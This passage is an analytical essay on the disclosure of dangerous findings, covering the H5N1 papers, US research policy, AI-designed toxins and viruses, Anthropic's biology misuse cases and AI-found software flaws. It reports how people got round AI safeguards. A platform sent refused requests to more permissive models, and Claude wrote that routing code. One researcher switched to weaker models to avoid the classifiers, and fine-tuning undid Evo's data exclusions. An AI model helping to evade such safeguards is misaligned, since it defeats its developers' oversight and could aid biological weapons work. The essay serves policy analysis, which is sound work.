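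The majority asked that Fouchier's paper contain no additional information that would enable someone to build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, and said such information would need separate consideration. The health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods. The attempt to withhold the details had delayed publication by a few months.

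### Rules that apply before the experiment

The board's members thought the argument had happened too late, and that someone should identify research of this kind before it begins, or at least long before a manuscript exists. The US government had just adopted that principle in a policy on "dual use research of concern", issued on 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's meeting. The term roughly means life-sciences research that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The policy's triggers included making an agent more lethal or more transmissible, and if milder precautions were not enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it (Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

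A second policy, in September 2014, extended the duty to universities and other institutions. According to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, federally funded scientists working with any of the 15 agents had to tell their institution about potentially worrying work. The health department did not issue rules on whether to fund experiments like Fouchier's until December 2017, after six years of debate by Klotz and Koblentz's count.

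In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) merged these rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 required both a listed agent and a listed outcome, such as increased virulence, according to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*. Category 2 covered experiments that could give any pathogen enhanced pandemic potential. Officials had to find that a Category 2 experiment's benefits justified its risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

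OSTP's 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* also addressed work done entirely on computers, which biologists call *in silico* research, and mentioned artificial intelligence by name. It encouraged institutions to review any computational model that could directly enable the design of a pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent, whoever funded it, and to plan how they would share the results. This is close to a hazard review for machine-discovered biology, but it was voluntary, and the policy was not due to take effect until 6 May 2025.

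### What is in force in December 2026

On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order called for a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. It also gave OSTP 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. On 7 May, NIH withdrew its notice on carrying out that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). OSTP approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order was signed.

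The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It uses a judgement about risk instead of a list of agents, so it can apply to any pathogen. It keeps the seven outcomes, which include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct agent. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of these outcomes if the consequences for society could be serious. The definition of such consequences expressly includes an information hazard. If a project only might produce one of the outcomes, an agency can fund it after a single independent body has reviewed it and helped to ensure that it stays outside the prohibited category.

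The policy is therefore in force, but the guidance and review body needed to apply it may not be in place. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every project already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agencies had issued the guidance and set up the review body. The deadlines for both have now passed.

| Measure | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
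|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the 2024 policy | 2 September 2025 | Approved on 20 July 2026 |
| Single independent review body | 18 October 2026 | Unclear whether it exists |
| Agency guidance for institutions | 17 November 2026 | Unclear whether agencies have issued it |
| Review committees at funded institutions | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Revised rules on screening DNA orders | 3 August 2025 | Apparently not issued |
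| Strategy for research without federal funding | 1 November 2025 | Apparently not issued; a working group is to explore options |

The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in June that, more than 400 days after the executive order, it was still unclear whether a new framework for screening DNA orders existed. ASPR's undated page *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* lists the framework as still to come. NIH is also rewriting its general laboratory safety rules, and took comments on a draft until 19 October.

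These rules mostly determine which experiments the government will pay for. The 2011 dispute was about publication, which the rules cover much less. Under the July 2026 policy, journals "should consider" adopting review procedures for risky papers, and a funded project's safety plan can cover how the researchers will share information. The policy does not set up the controlled-access system that the board called for in 2012. If a privately funded laboratory abroad sent *Science* a similar paper, the editors would face much the same choice as before.

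### The complaint that review slows useful work

Many microbiologists think the rules will stop research that protects people. The American Society for Microbiology said the July policy defines its categories so broadly that it would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the money would be better spent on safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, called the policy an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease.

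Gronvall's remark appears in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report that also gives the most useful evidence for the complaint. Of 40 projects the government suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions also included some antibody research with no direct connection to pathogens. Tuberculosis projects may have been suspended so often because tuberculosis researchers study drug resistance, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. If so, the rule covered a routine subject of medical research as well as the experiments it was written for.

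Biosecurity advocates reply that one bad experiment could do enormous harm, and that the promised benefits often don't arrive. At the signing of the executive order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued that such research does not protect anyone from pandemics and might start one by accident (Reason, 2025). The dissenters on the board had made a more careful version of this argument in 2012, doubting that surveillance teams could use the mutation data in time. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, supporters of the 2024 policy called the older restrictions insufficient and wanted concrete rules about when high-risk work could go ahead.

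The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for tighter control, but he thinks officials could apply the July policy too permissively or too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The scientists seem right to object to vague rules, but not to review itself. The new review body is supposed to answer within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases. The suspended projects had already been on hold for about a year when the policy came out, because the government had not yet written its rules. Vague rules do more harm when the penalties are heavy. An institution that fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, so a cautious university may steer its staff away from whole subjects.

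### A finding made by a private company's model

Suppose that a company with no federal life-sciences funding uses an AI model to look for vaccine targets, and the model identifies a change that would help a virus escape existing immunity. The finding is so far only text and numbers on the company's computers. (AI systems have already designed toxins and viruses, so the example is not far-fetched.)

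Under the 2012 and 2014 rules, the first question would have been whether the virus was on the list. A model might well find danger in an organism that nobody had thought to list, so the July 2026 policy suits machine discovery better in this respect. The finding also matches one of the seven outcomes, disrupting immunity.

It probably fails the rest of the test. The policy covers research "with a biological agent", which it defines as an organism, infectious material or a component of one, and a sequence in a computer file doesn't easily fit that definition. In any case, the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The company also receives no federal life-sciences money, so the government only "strongly encourages" it to set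 up equivalent oversight. The only pressure is a warning that failure to do so may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracts, which an AI company that sells to the government might take seriously.

According to the Congressional Research Service, federal law regulates private laboratories that possess, use or transfer certain dangerous agents, but the company has none of these agents. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill that reached the full Senate in 2025, would create a permanent board to review proposals for federal funding, so it wouldn't apply to this company either.

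If the company took even one federal life-sciences grant, it would have to check all its life-sciences research against the policy's definitions, including work it paid for itself. It would matter more if a federally funded laboratory proposed to make the altered virus, because the policy would then apply at once, even though the idea had come from a computer.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. A design can't infect anyone until someone builds it, and a rule that covered all computational biology would catch a great deal of harmless work. But the company could by then have published the finding or taught it to many people, some of whom will never apply for a federal grant. Orders for synthetic DNA are a better place for a check, because many people who want to build a design must buy the DNA from a supplier, whoever funds them. For machine-discovered knowledge, the missing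 screening framework is therefore a more serious gap than the delays over grants. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among those who signed a June 2026 open letter asking Congress to make such screening mandatory, as Nextgov reported in *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

For now, the company that makes an AI model decides which biological research it will help with. OSTP has promised that a group of officials from several agencies will monitor AI in biology, but this falls short of review. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous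 viruses. Anthropic admitted that intent was hard to determine. It judged these cases under its own rules, whereas a federal panel would have had to examine experiments of this kind if the same researchers had applied for a US grant.

One part of the July policy would suit an AI company. When funded research unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous work, the lead scientist must stop at once and, within 24 hours, notify a named contact at the institution, its review committee and the funding agency. Nearly every dangerous finding from a general-purpose model would be unexpected, so a company could adopt the same procedure by naming the contact in advance and giving staff the authority to halt a run. The company would still have no agency to notify, and the procedure would start only when somebody recognised what the model had found.

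## Toxins, proteins and viruses designed with AI

Several research teams have had to decide for themselves what to do with dangerous designs from an AI model. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, of a small American drug-discovery company, and colleagues described a model that had generated about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. A Microsoft team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz found that AI could redesign known toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer detected them, and published the finding in *Science* in October 2025. Brian Hie's group at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, used AI to design whole virus genomes. All these teams published their main result but withheld different information.

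| Team | What the AI produced | Published | Withheld | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina and colleagues | About 40,000 molecules predicted to be toxic | The result, described in general terms | The new molecules | The authors |
| Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues | Thousands of redesigned toxins, as computer files | The weakness in screening, once a fix was in use | Sensitive data and software, except to approved researchers | The authors, after wide consultation and with the journal's agreement |
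| Hie's group | Working viruses that infect bacteria | The results, and the AI models for anyone to download | Data on harmful viruses, kept out of the models' training | The models' developers |

### A list of possible poisons

Urbina and colleagues used their model to look for medicines, and it normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons control, they had it look for toxic molecules instead. Its list included known chemical weapons that were absent from the training data, which suggests that at least some of the predictions were sound. Other molecules were new, and the model predicted that some would be more poisonous than the known weapons. The team made none of them, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted.

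The researchers published the warning but withheld the list. The US advisory board had proposed much the same approach for the bird flu papers, but the choice was easier here because a list of untested poisons has few legitimate uses, whereas health officials could hope to use the details of the flu experiments. Withholding the list therefore did little harm to science.

Withholding the list may not have achieved much either. Other chemists had similar software, and the computing took an afternoon. Urbina and colleagues acknowledged that erasing the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate them. A specialist who had read the paper could probably have rediscovered them quickly. Withholding the list mainly hindered people who could not have built the model, and many of them would also have struggled to make the molecules.

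A delay would have achieved nothing because there was no fix to wait for. The paper did work as a warning. Researchers still cite it as evidence that AI for drug discovery could also help people who want to do harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is a recent paper that does so.

### A weakness fixed before publication

In late 2023 Horvitz, at Microsoft, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Wittmann whether freely available tools could rewrite a toxin while preserving its structure. A protein's structure largely determines what it does, but screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, so a rewritten toxin might still work without being recognized. Horvitz recalls in a Microsoft Research podcast that thousands of rewritten versions of one well-known toxin got past the software at two large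 DNA suppliers.

The team told a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. It then spent ten months working confidentially with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop a fix, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The team followed a practice from computer security, where researchers often keep a new flaw secret until users have a patch. It released a first paper in December 2024 and the *Science* paper ten months later.

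This worked partly because there were so few defenders. The suppliers' trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has a little over 40 members in 10 countries. Its members, though competitors, cooperate on screening, so the fix could reach much of the industry without a public announcement. A flaw that millions of people had to repair for themselves would have been much harder to handle this way.

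The fix has held up fairly well. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched screening tools on fragments of 5,505 protein sequences, nearly all of them redesigned. Two tools performed well without further changes. Another missed too many fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. A separate laboratory study using harmless proteins also suggested that current design tools may not be able to make a protein that both works and evades the patched software.

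The protection is temporary, however, because the patched tools still depend on resemblance to known sequences. Wittmann and colleagues expect them to become less effective as AI designs become less like anything in nature. Software that judges sequences by their function is not ready for use. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* raises a similar worry about official lists, because the main US list of regulated agents and toxins has only 63 entries and a new design might match none of them.

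### Tiered access through IBBIS

Even with the fix in place, the team didn't want to publish everything. It asked government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts what to do. Some wanted full publication so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on tiered access, which gives readers different amounts of detail according to who they are and what they need. It handed the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva.

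IBBIS keeps the data and code in several tiers by hazard. The lowest contains low-risk summaries, a higher one sensitive technical data, and the highest the most critical software. The tiers matter because applicants need different things. For example, a company testing a new screening product might need some redesigned sequences but not the software that generated them.

Researchers who want access give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Approved applicants sign an individually tailored agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

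*Science* normally expects authors to make the data behind a paper available to readers. In this case its editors accepted that some readers would have to apply to IBBIS for access, and the journal did not take on judging the applicants itself. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the restricted material "in perpetuity". It is modelled on the endowment for a study of AI at Stanford University, which is meant to last as long as the university does. The rules allow the material to be declassified once the risk has fallen, and allow another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

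This is close to the system that the US advisory board called for in 2012. IBBIS has an easier task than the board did, because the people who need the screening data are mostly software developers and a few academics, rather than health officials in many countries. It isn't clear that one committee could handle hundreds of urgent requests.

Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused, or how long a decision takes. The only visible further use of the arrangement is for the supplementary data from Wittmann and colleagues' 2026 study. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is too strict, too lenient or idle. A count of applications and refusals would reveal nothing hazardous, so IBBIS could reasonably publish one each year.

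### Viruses designed with genome models

A genome model learns from DNA sequences roughly as a language model learns from text, and can then propose new sequences. In September 2025 Hie's group reported using the Evo family of genome models to design complete virus genomes. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, and others like them might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. In August 2026 Kovac reported in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that designs from a newer model, Evo 2, had done better in laboratory tests than the researchers expected.

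The developers of Evo left data on harmful viruses out of the model's training so that it would be poor at designing them. They could then release the model openly, and the group could publish its work on bacterial viruses, with less fear of helping someone make a weapon. If this works, no reviewer has to examine each design, because the model can't produce dangerous ones.

CSIS reports that users of the first Evo model could undo the precaution through further training. A developer cannot prevent this once it has released a model's weights. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025. It also cites an investigation that rated 13 tools as high-risk, eight of them open-source.

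The published viruses pose little direct danger to people. The larger hazard is the demonstration that AI can design an entire working viral genome. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Guerra (2026) calls for layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled biological weapon. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* suggests that such layers could go in the AI models, the screening of DNA orders and surveillance for outbreaks. Pappas writes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* that research is outpacing regulation. The July 2026 federal policy mostly leaves purely computational design alone.

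Hiding the virus results would have done little good, because the models were already public. The earlier decision to release the models mattered more, and it also made available whatever biological knowledge other people might extract from their weights. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiered access to the tools themselves. This would make illegitimate use less likely and give developers a basis for overseeing how people use their tools. Tiered access resembles the IBBIS arrangement but applies before anyone has made a discovery. It can't do much about tools that people have already downloaded, and a university group that releases free software may have no staff to vet users.

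### Five cases at Anthropic

A company that runs a model on its own computers can decide on each request separately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives details of the five biology cases mentioned earlier.

In the first case, a safety classifier, a program that checks for dangerous content, blocked help with a grant application for a project to alter how a virus spreads and evades immunity. The application appeared to come from civilians, but the work would be done at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that routed biology questions to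 more permissive models, because the developer had described the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals, the subject of the 2011 dispute. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis.

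The classifiers let through most of the work in the other cases. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The project's stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing one of the genes that help its family of viruses disable the immune system. In the fourth case, a researcher catalogued venom molecules and built software to optimise them. The stated purpose was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also included molecules that paralyse. In the fifth, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins they were.

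Little of this was machine-discovered knowledge in the strict sense, since Claude mostly helped people with plans they already had. The optimised venoms and redesigned toxins come closest. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, so the classifiers did not block experts' work on new compounds.

The third case shows why the choice is hard. Knowing which gene disables an immune defence is as useful to someone who wants to strengthen a virus as to someone who wants to weaken it, so Claude could not have worded its answer to serve only a vaccine developer. Anthropic concluded that in areas like this a classifier can't both allow the benefit and prevent the harm. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with checks on the account and the institution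 and some record of what people do.

So the company would judge the person asking more than the answer. It had already done this to some extent when it banned the accounts in the last two cases for evading its regional restrictions, which have nothing to do with biology. A researcher doing the same work in a permitted country might have kept the account. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, the company says misuse is hard to detect because vaccine research can look like weapons research, and that it erred on the side of caution in all five cases because of the possible consequences. It was more cautious in banning accounts than in answering questions, since three of the five users had received most of their answers before the bans.

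Checking users can also fail, because they may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. Such a scientist would honestly pass any test of personal intentions. The provider would have to judge the institution instead, and it would usually know less about foreign institutions than an intelligence agency does. Judging by institution could also exclude many harmless people. In one 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

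Anthropic also had to decide how much of this to publish. It withheld the institutions, countries and research techniques, and did not accuse the scientists of intending harm. It said it was also withholding the specific agents, yet it named the virus or virus family in the first three cases. The account is mostly a warning without details, so outsiders can't check the company's judgement of how dangerous each project was. Anthropic does not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but Kaelber (2026) observes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that they have intensified the debate over whether to slow AI development.

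### Whether attackers lack information

How much it helps to withhold a design depends on what a would-be attacker is missing. If information is the main obstacle, a published design or a helpful model could let the attack succeed. Otherwise the attacker still needs materials, equipment and tacit skill, which people learn by doing laboratory work and find hard to write down.

The novice-uplift study of February 2026 is the best evidence in these sources that information matters. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions both with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical training mostly did one programming task each, either with or without AI. Everyone could search the internet, and those with AI could also use several leading models of mid-2025. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest of the eight sets of tasks.

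Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), based on a change in odds from 1:19 to about 1:4.6.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On one virology test they averaged 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. The experts were at some disadvantage, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and novices with AI scored 25%. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

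The exception among the eight was a long virology task in which the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. There, the advantage of having AI disappeared, with people scoring 58% without it and 53% with it. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. Still, it suggests that AI helped elsewhere partly by finding the right information, and that one well-chosen paper could do the same. If so, decisions about what to publish matter even when everyone has a chatbot.

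About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The researchers observed that a refusal was often less effective than a plausible wrong answer, because a user who is refused knows to try somewhere else. The platform in Anthropic's first case automatically tried elsewhere after a refusal. But a model that gave wrong answers to suspicious questions would also mislead vaccine researchers, whose questions can look the same.

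But none of these tasks took place in a laboratory. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS told Microsoft Research that engineering biology is difficult, and that a biological threat can't do harm until someone physically produces it. The record of AI design so far supports this. Urbina's molecules exist only as predictions. In the laboratory study of redesigned proteins, it was hard to preserve function while changing the sequence enough to escape screening. Even in Hie's expert group, about 95% of the virus designs failed. The novice study calls the step from digital tasks to laboratory work an urgent open question.

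Tacit skill may not remain a barrier, though. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangerous capabilities of the company's models, has argued that sufficiently advanced AI may supply practical knowledge that is otherwise hard to get. It might do this partly by correcting mistakes. The novice study's analysis suggests that correcting people's major errors may account for more of the improvement than explaining things to them, and correcting errors is much of what an experienced colleague does at the laboratory bench. A model that can't see the bench has to rely on the novice's description of what went wrong, so the benefit in a laboratory could be smaller.

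People disagree partly because they are considering different attackers. A novice with a dangerous design still has to obtain the materials and make it work, which for now seems to be the harder part. A state laboratory already has the staff and equipment, so a new design might be what it lacks. The novice study used questions whose answers experts already knew, so it provides little evidence about state laboratories, which would gain most from a machine's discoveries. Anthropic's classifiers were also designed mainly with novices in mind.

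Controls on materials have a similar gap. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks the United States to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and keep records, so that investigators could trace a threat even if no single sequence had looked suspicious. This would help against anyone who has to buy DNA from a regulated supplier, but a government programme could make its own. Withholding the design may then be the only obstacle left, though such a programme is also among the most likely to rediscover it.

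## Software flaws found by AI and reported before publication

The Microsoft team followed coordinated disclosure when it handled the gap in DNA screening. This is the computer security practice of first telling the people who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after an agreed delay. The practice dates from a time when skilled people needed a long time to find serious flaws. AI systems now find thousands of them, and anyone else with a similar system may find the same ones.

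### From private report to public notice

Typically, a researcher who finds a software flaw that an attacker could exploit reports it privately to the program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The maintainers check the report, judge how serious the flaw is and give it a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The two sides agree on a publication date, often no more than 90 days after the report.

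The maintainers then write a patch, a correction to the code. They may send it in advance to companies that distribute the program, which agree to an embargo, a promise to release nothing before a set date. On that date everyone releases the patch with a public notice, and the researcher publishes the technical details then or some weeks later. If the maintainers miss the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway.

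Reporting a flaw to the company before publishing it is a compromise between two older positions. Many software companies wanted researchers to report flaws only to them and never publish them. Researchers complained that companies then left flaws unfixed because customers didn't know to ask for a fix, and from 1993 they published full details on a mailing list called Bugtraq. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that users could switch the faulty program off, and that only embarrassment made companies act. The case against full publication grew stronger in 2001, when worms spread across the internet through flaws that were already public. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of working attack code "information anarchy".

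A deadline gives the company a head start while keeping most of the pressure on it. This works best when a single maintainer can fix the problem, because only a few people need to know about it and little needs to stay secret once users have installed the patch. There was no equivalent of a patch for the bird flu papers. There is also none for mathematical weaknesses in encryption that no single maintainer can repair, like those described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

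### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to about 50 partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said the model was good enough at finding flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare, according to the developer Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Withholding one flaw does little good if anyone can use the model to find another, so Anthropic restricted the model as well as its results. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, as it reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

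Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, gives the totals for that scan, and Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds the results of outside checks. The position in late May was:

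| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Potential flaws the model flagged | 23,019 |
| Of these, estimated high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| Findings that outside firms checked | 1,752, of which 90.6% were real |
| High or critical flaws Anthropic had reported | 530 |
| Of these, patched | 75 |
| Patched and described in a public notice | 65 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The figure was low partly because most of the reports were still within the 90 days that Anthropic's policy allows, and because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to the work of already overworked maintainers, even though it was disclosing flaws fairly slowly. It put the average time to a patch at two weeks, though that presumably covers only the flaws already fixed, so the eventual average will probably be longer.

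Most of the findings in the second row had not yet reached a maintainer. Some will turn out to be mistaken or minor, but Anthropic was holding a long list of probable flaws in software that many people rely on. A thief who copied the list would know about the flaws before nearly every maintainer whose software was on it.

Other developers have made different choices about deadlines. OpenAI's disclosure policy, published in 2025, sets no fixed deadline by default, because the company thinks rigid deadlines put pressure on the software's developers. This is easier on overworked volunteers but gives up the main advantage of a deadline. In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, early enough for the developers to fix it before it appeared in an official release. In August 2025 Google listed 20 more of the agent's findings and withheld the details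 until patches were ready. Google keeps to a 90-day deadline, but in 2025 it also began a trial of publicly naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw. This helps the companies that will have to distribute a patch, but it also shows attackers where to look, and the PHP case below suggests that this may now help them a lot.

### Proving later what a finder knew earlier

When a company says it has found thousands of flaws but can't describe them, outsiders have to trust it. Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details for many of the unpatched flaws it had found with Mythos Preview, and promised to reveal the details after a fix. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string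 to the text, or to find two texts that give the same string.

The finder writes a full report and publishes only its hash, with a publicly visible date. Once a patch is out, the finder publishes the report. Anyone can then compute the report's hash and compare it with the one published earlier. If they match, the finder must have had exactly that report on the earlier date.

Publishing the hash of a report can reveal the flaw if the report is easy to guess. If a report says only which of 10 million lines of code contains a flaw, an attacker could hash all 10 million possible reports in seconds and see which one matches the published hash. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the report before hashing it. With a 128-bit number, the attacker would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each line.

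A matching hash proves that the finder had a text at a certain time, but it doesn't show that the flaw is real or that the finder told the maintainers promptly. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the flaw is real. A finder could also publish a hundred hashes and later reveal only the reports that turned out to be right, so outsiders should count the hashes for which the finder never reveals a report.

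### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. In 2024 one of its developers, while fixing a problem found in an outside security audit, noticed the first signs of a fault in how PHP handles memory. Nobody found a way to exploit it. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

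On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a fault that an attacker could use to run code on a web server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported it on 24 August. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the danger clear.

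People had therefore seen the fault before any machine found it. The new discovery was that the fault was dangerous, and it was fixed as a result. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits a mixture of new researchers and AI.

The three reports also give some evidence of how quickly a flaw can be rediscovered, as other capable groups found the same one within 13 days of the first report. These groups were not wholly independent, since Calif was working with OpenAI's models, and they may have been better equipped than most criminals. But a maintainer who receives the same flaw from several finders has good reason to assume that someone who would exploit it will find it too.

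Secrecy was probably still right, even though rediscovery happened this fast. The PHP team had already made the repair its top priority, so publishing in August might have saved very little time. The team had patches for two related critical flaws ready for release on 22 October, within the usual 90 days.

### The leak and the broken embargo

*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, with an exaggerated severity score but no technical details. The PHP team moved the release forward to 21 October. It didn't release the patch immediately because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. Five hours after the leak, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread,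 and the PHP Foundation thinks they helped other people who were trying to build an attack.

Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of software, released its patched copies at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, about six hours before everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision in a post, which *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (ericlbarnes, 2026) describes and criticises. Lorenc cited how much was already public, reports of attacks, and how easily Chainguard had found the flaw itself. On 16 October, one of the original researchers had told the company that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and a frontier AI model with only a basic prompt.

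Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation's board replied that the reports described people probing servers, and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. Nearly 100 vendors were keeping the same embargo. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the patch while other users waited for it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

The critics seem right about the decision. Six hours' extra protection for people who used Chainguard's copies was a small gain, and one company took the risk on behalf of everybody else. The embargo also shows how the unilateralist's curse grows with the number of people who know a secret. Lorenc's evidence of how easily the fault could be found is still worrying. With a vague hint and an AI model, an expert team took one night to find a fault whose danger PHP's own developers had failed to establish in 2024.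 As models shorten this kind of search, it becomes less safe to name an affected product before its patch is ready.

### What attackers did

Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October, many because their owners feared an attack. Dowling (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* that the British government took down 32 services, mostly as a precaution. Japanese banks went offline too.

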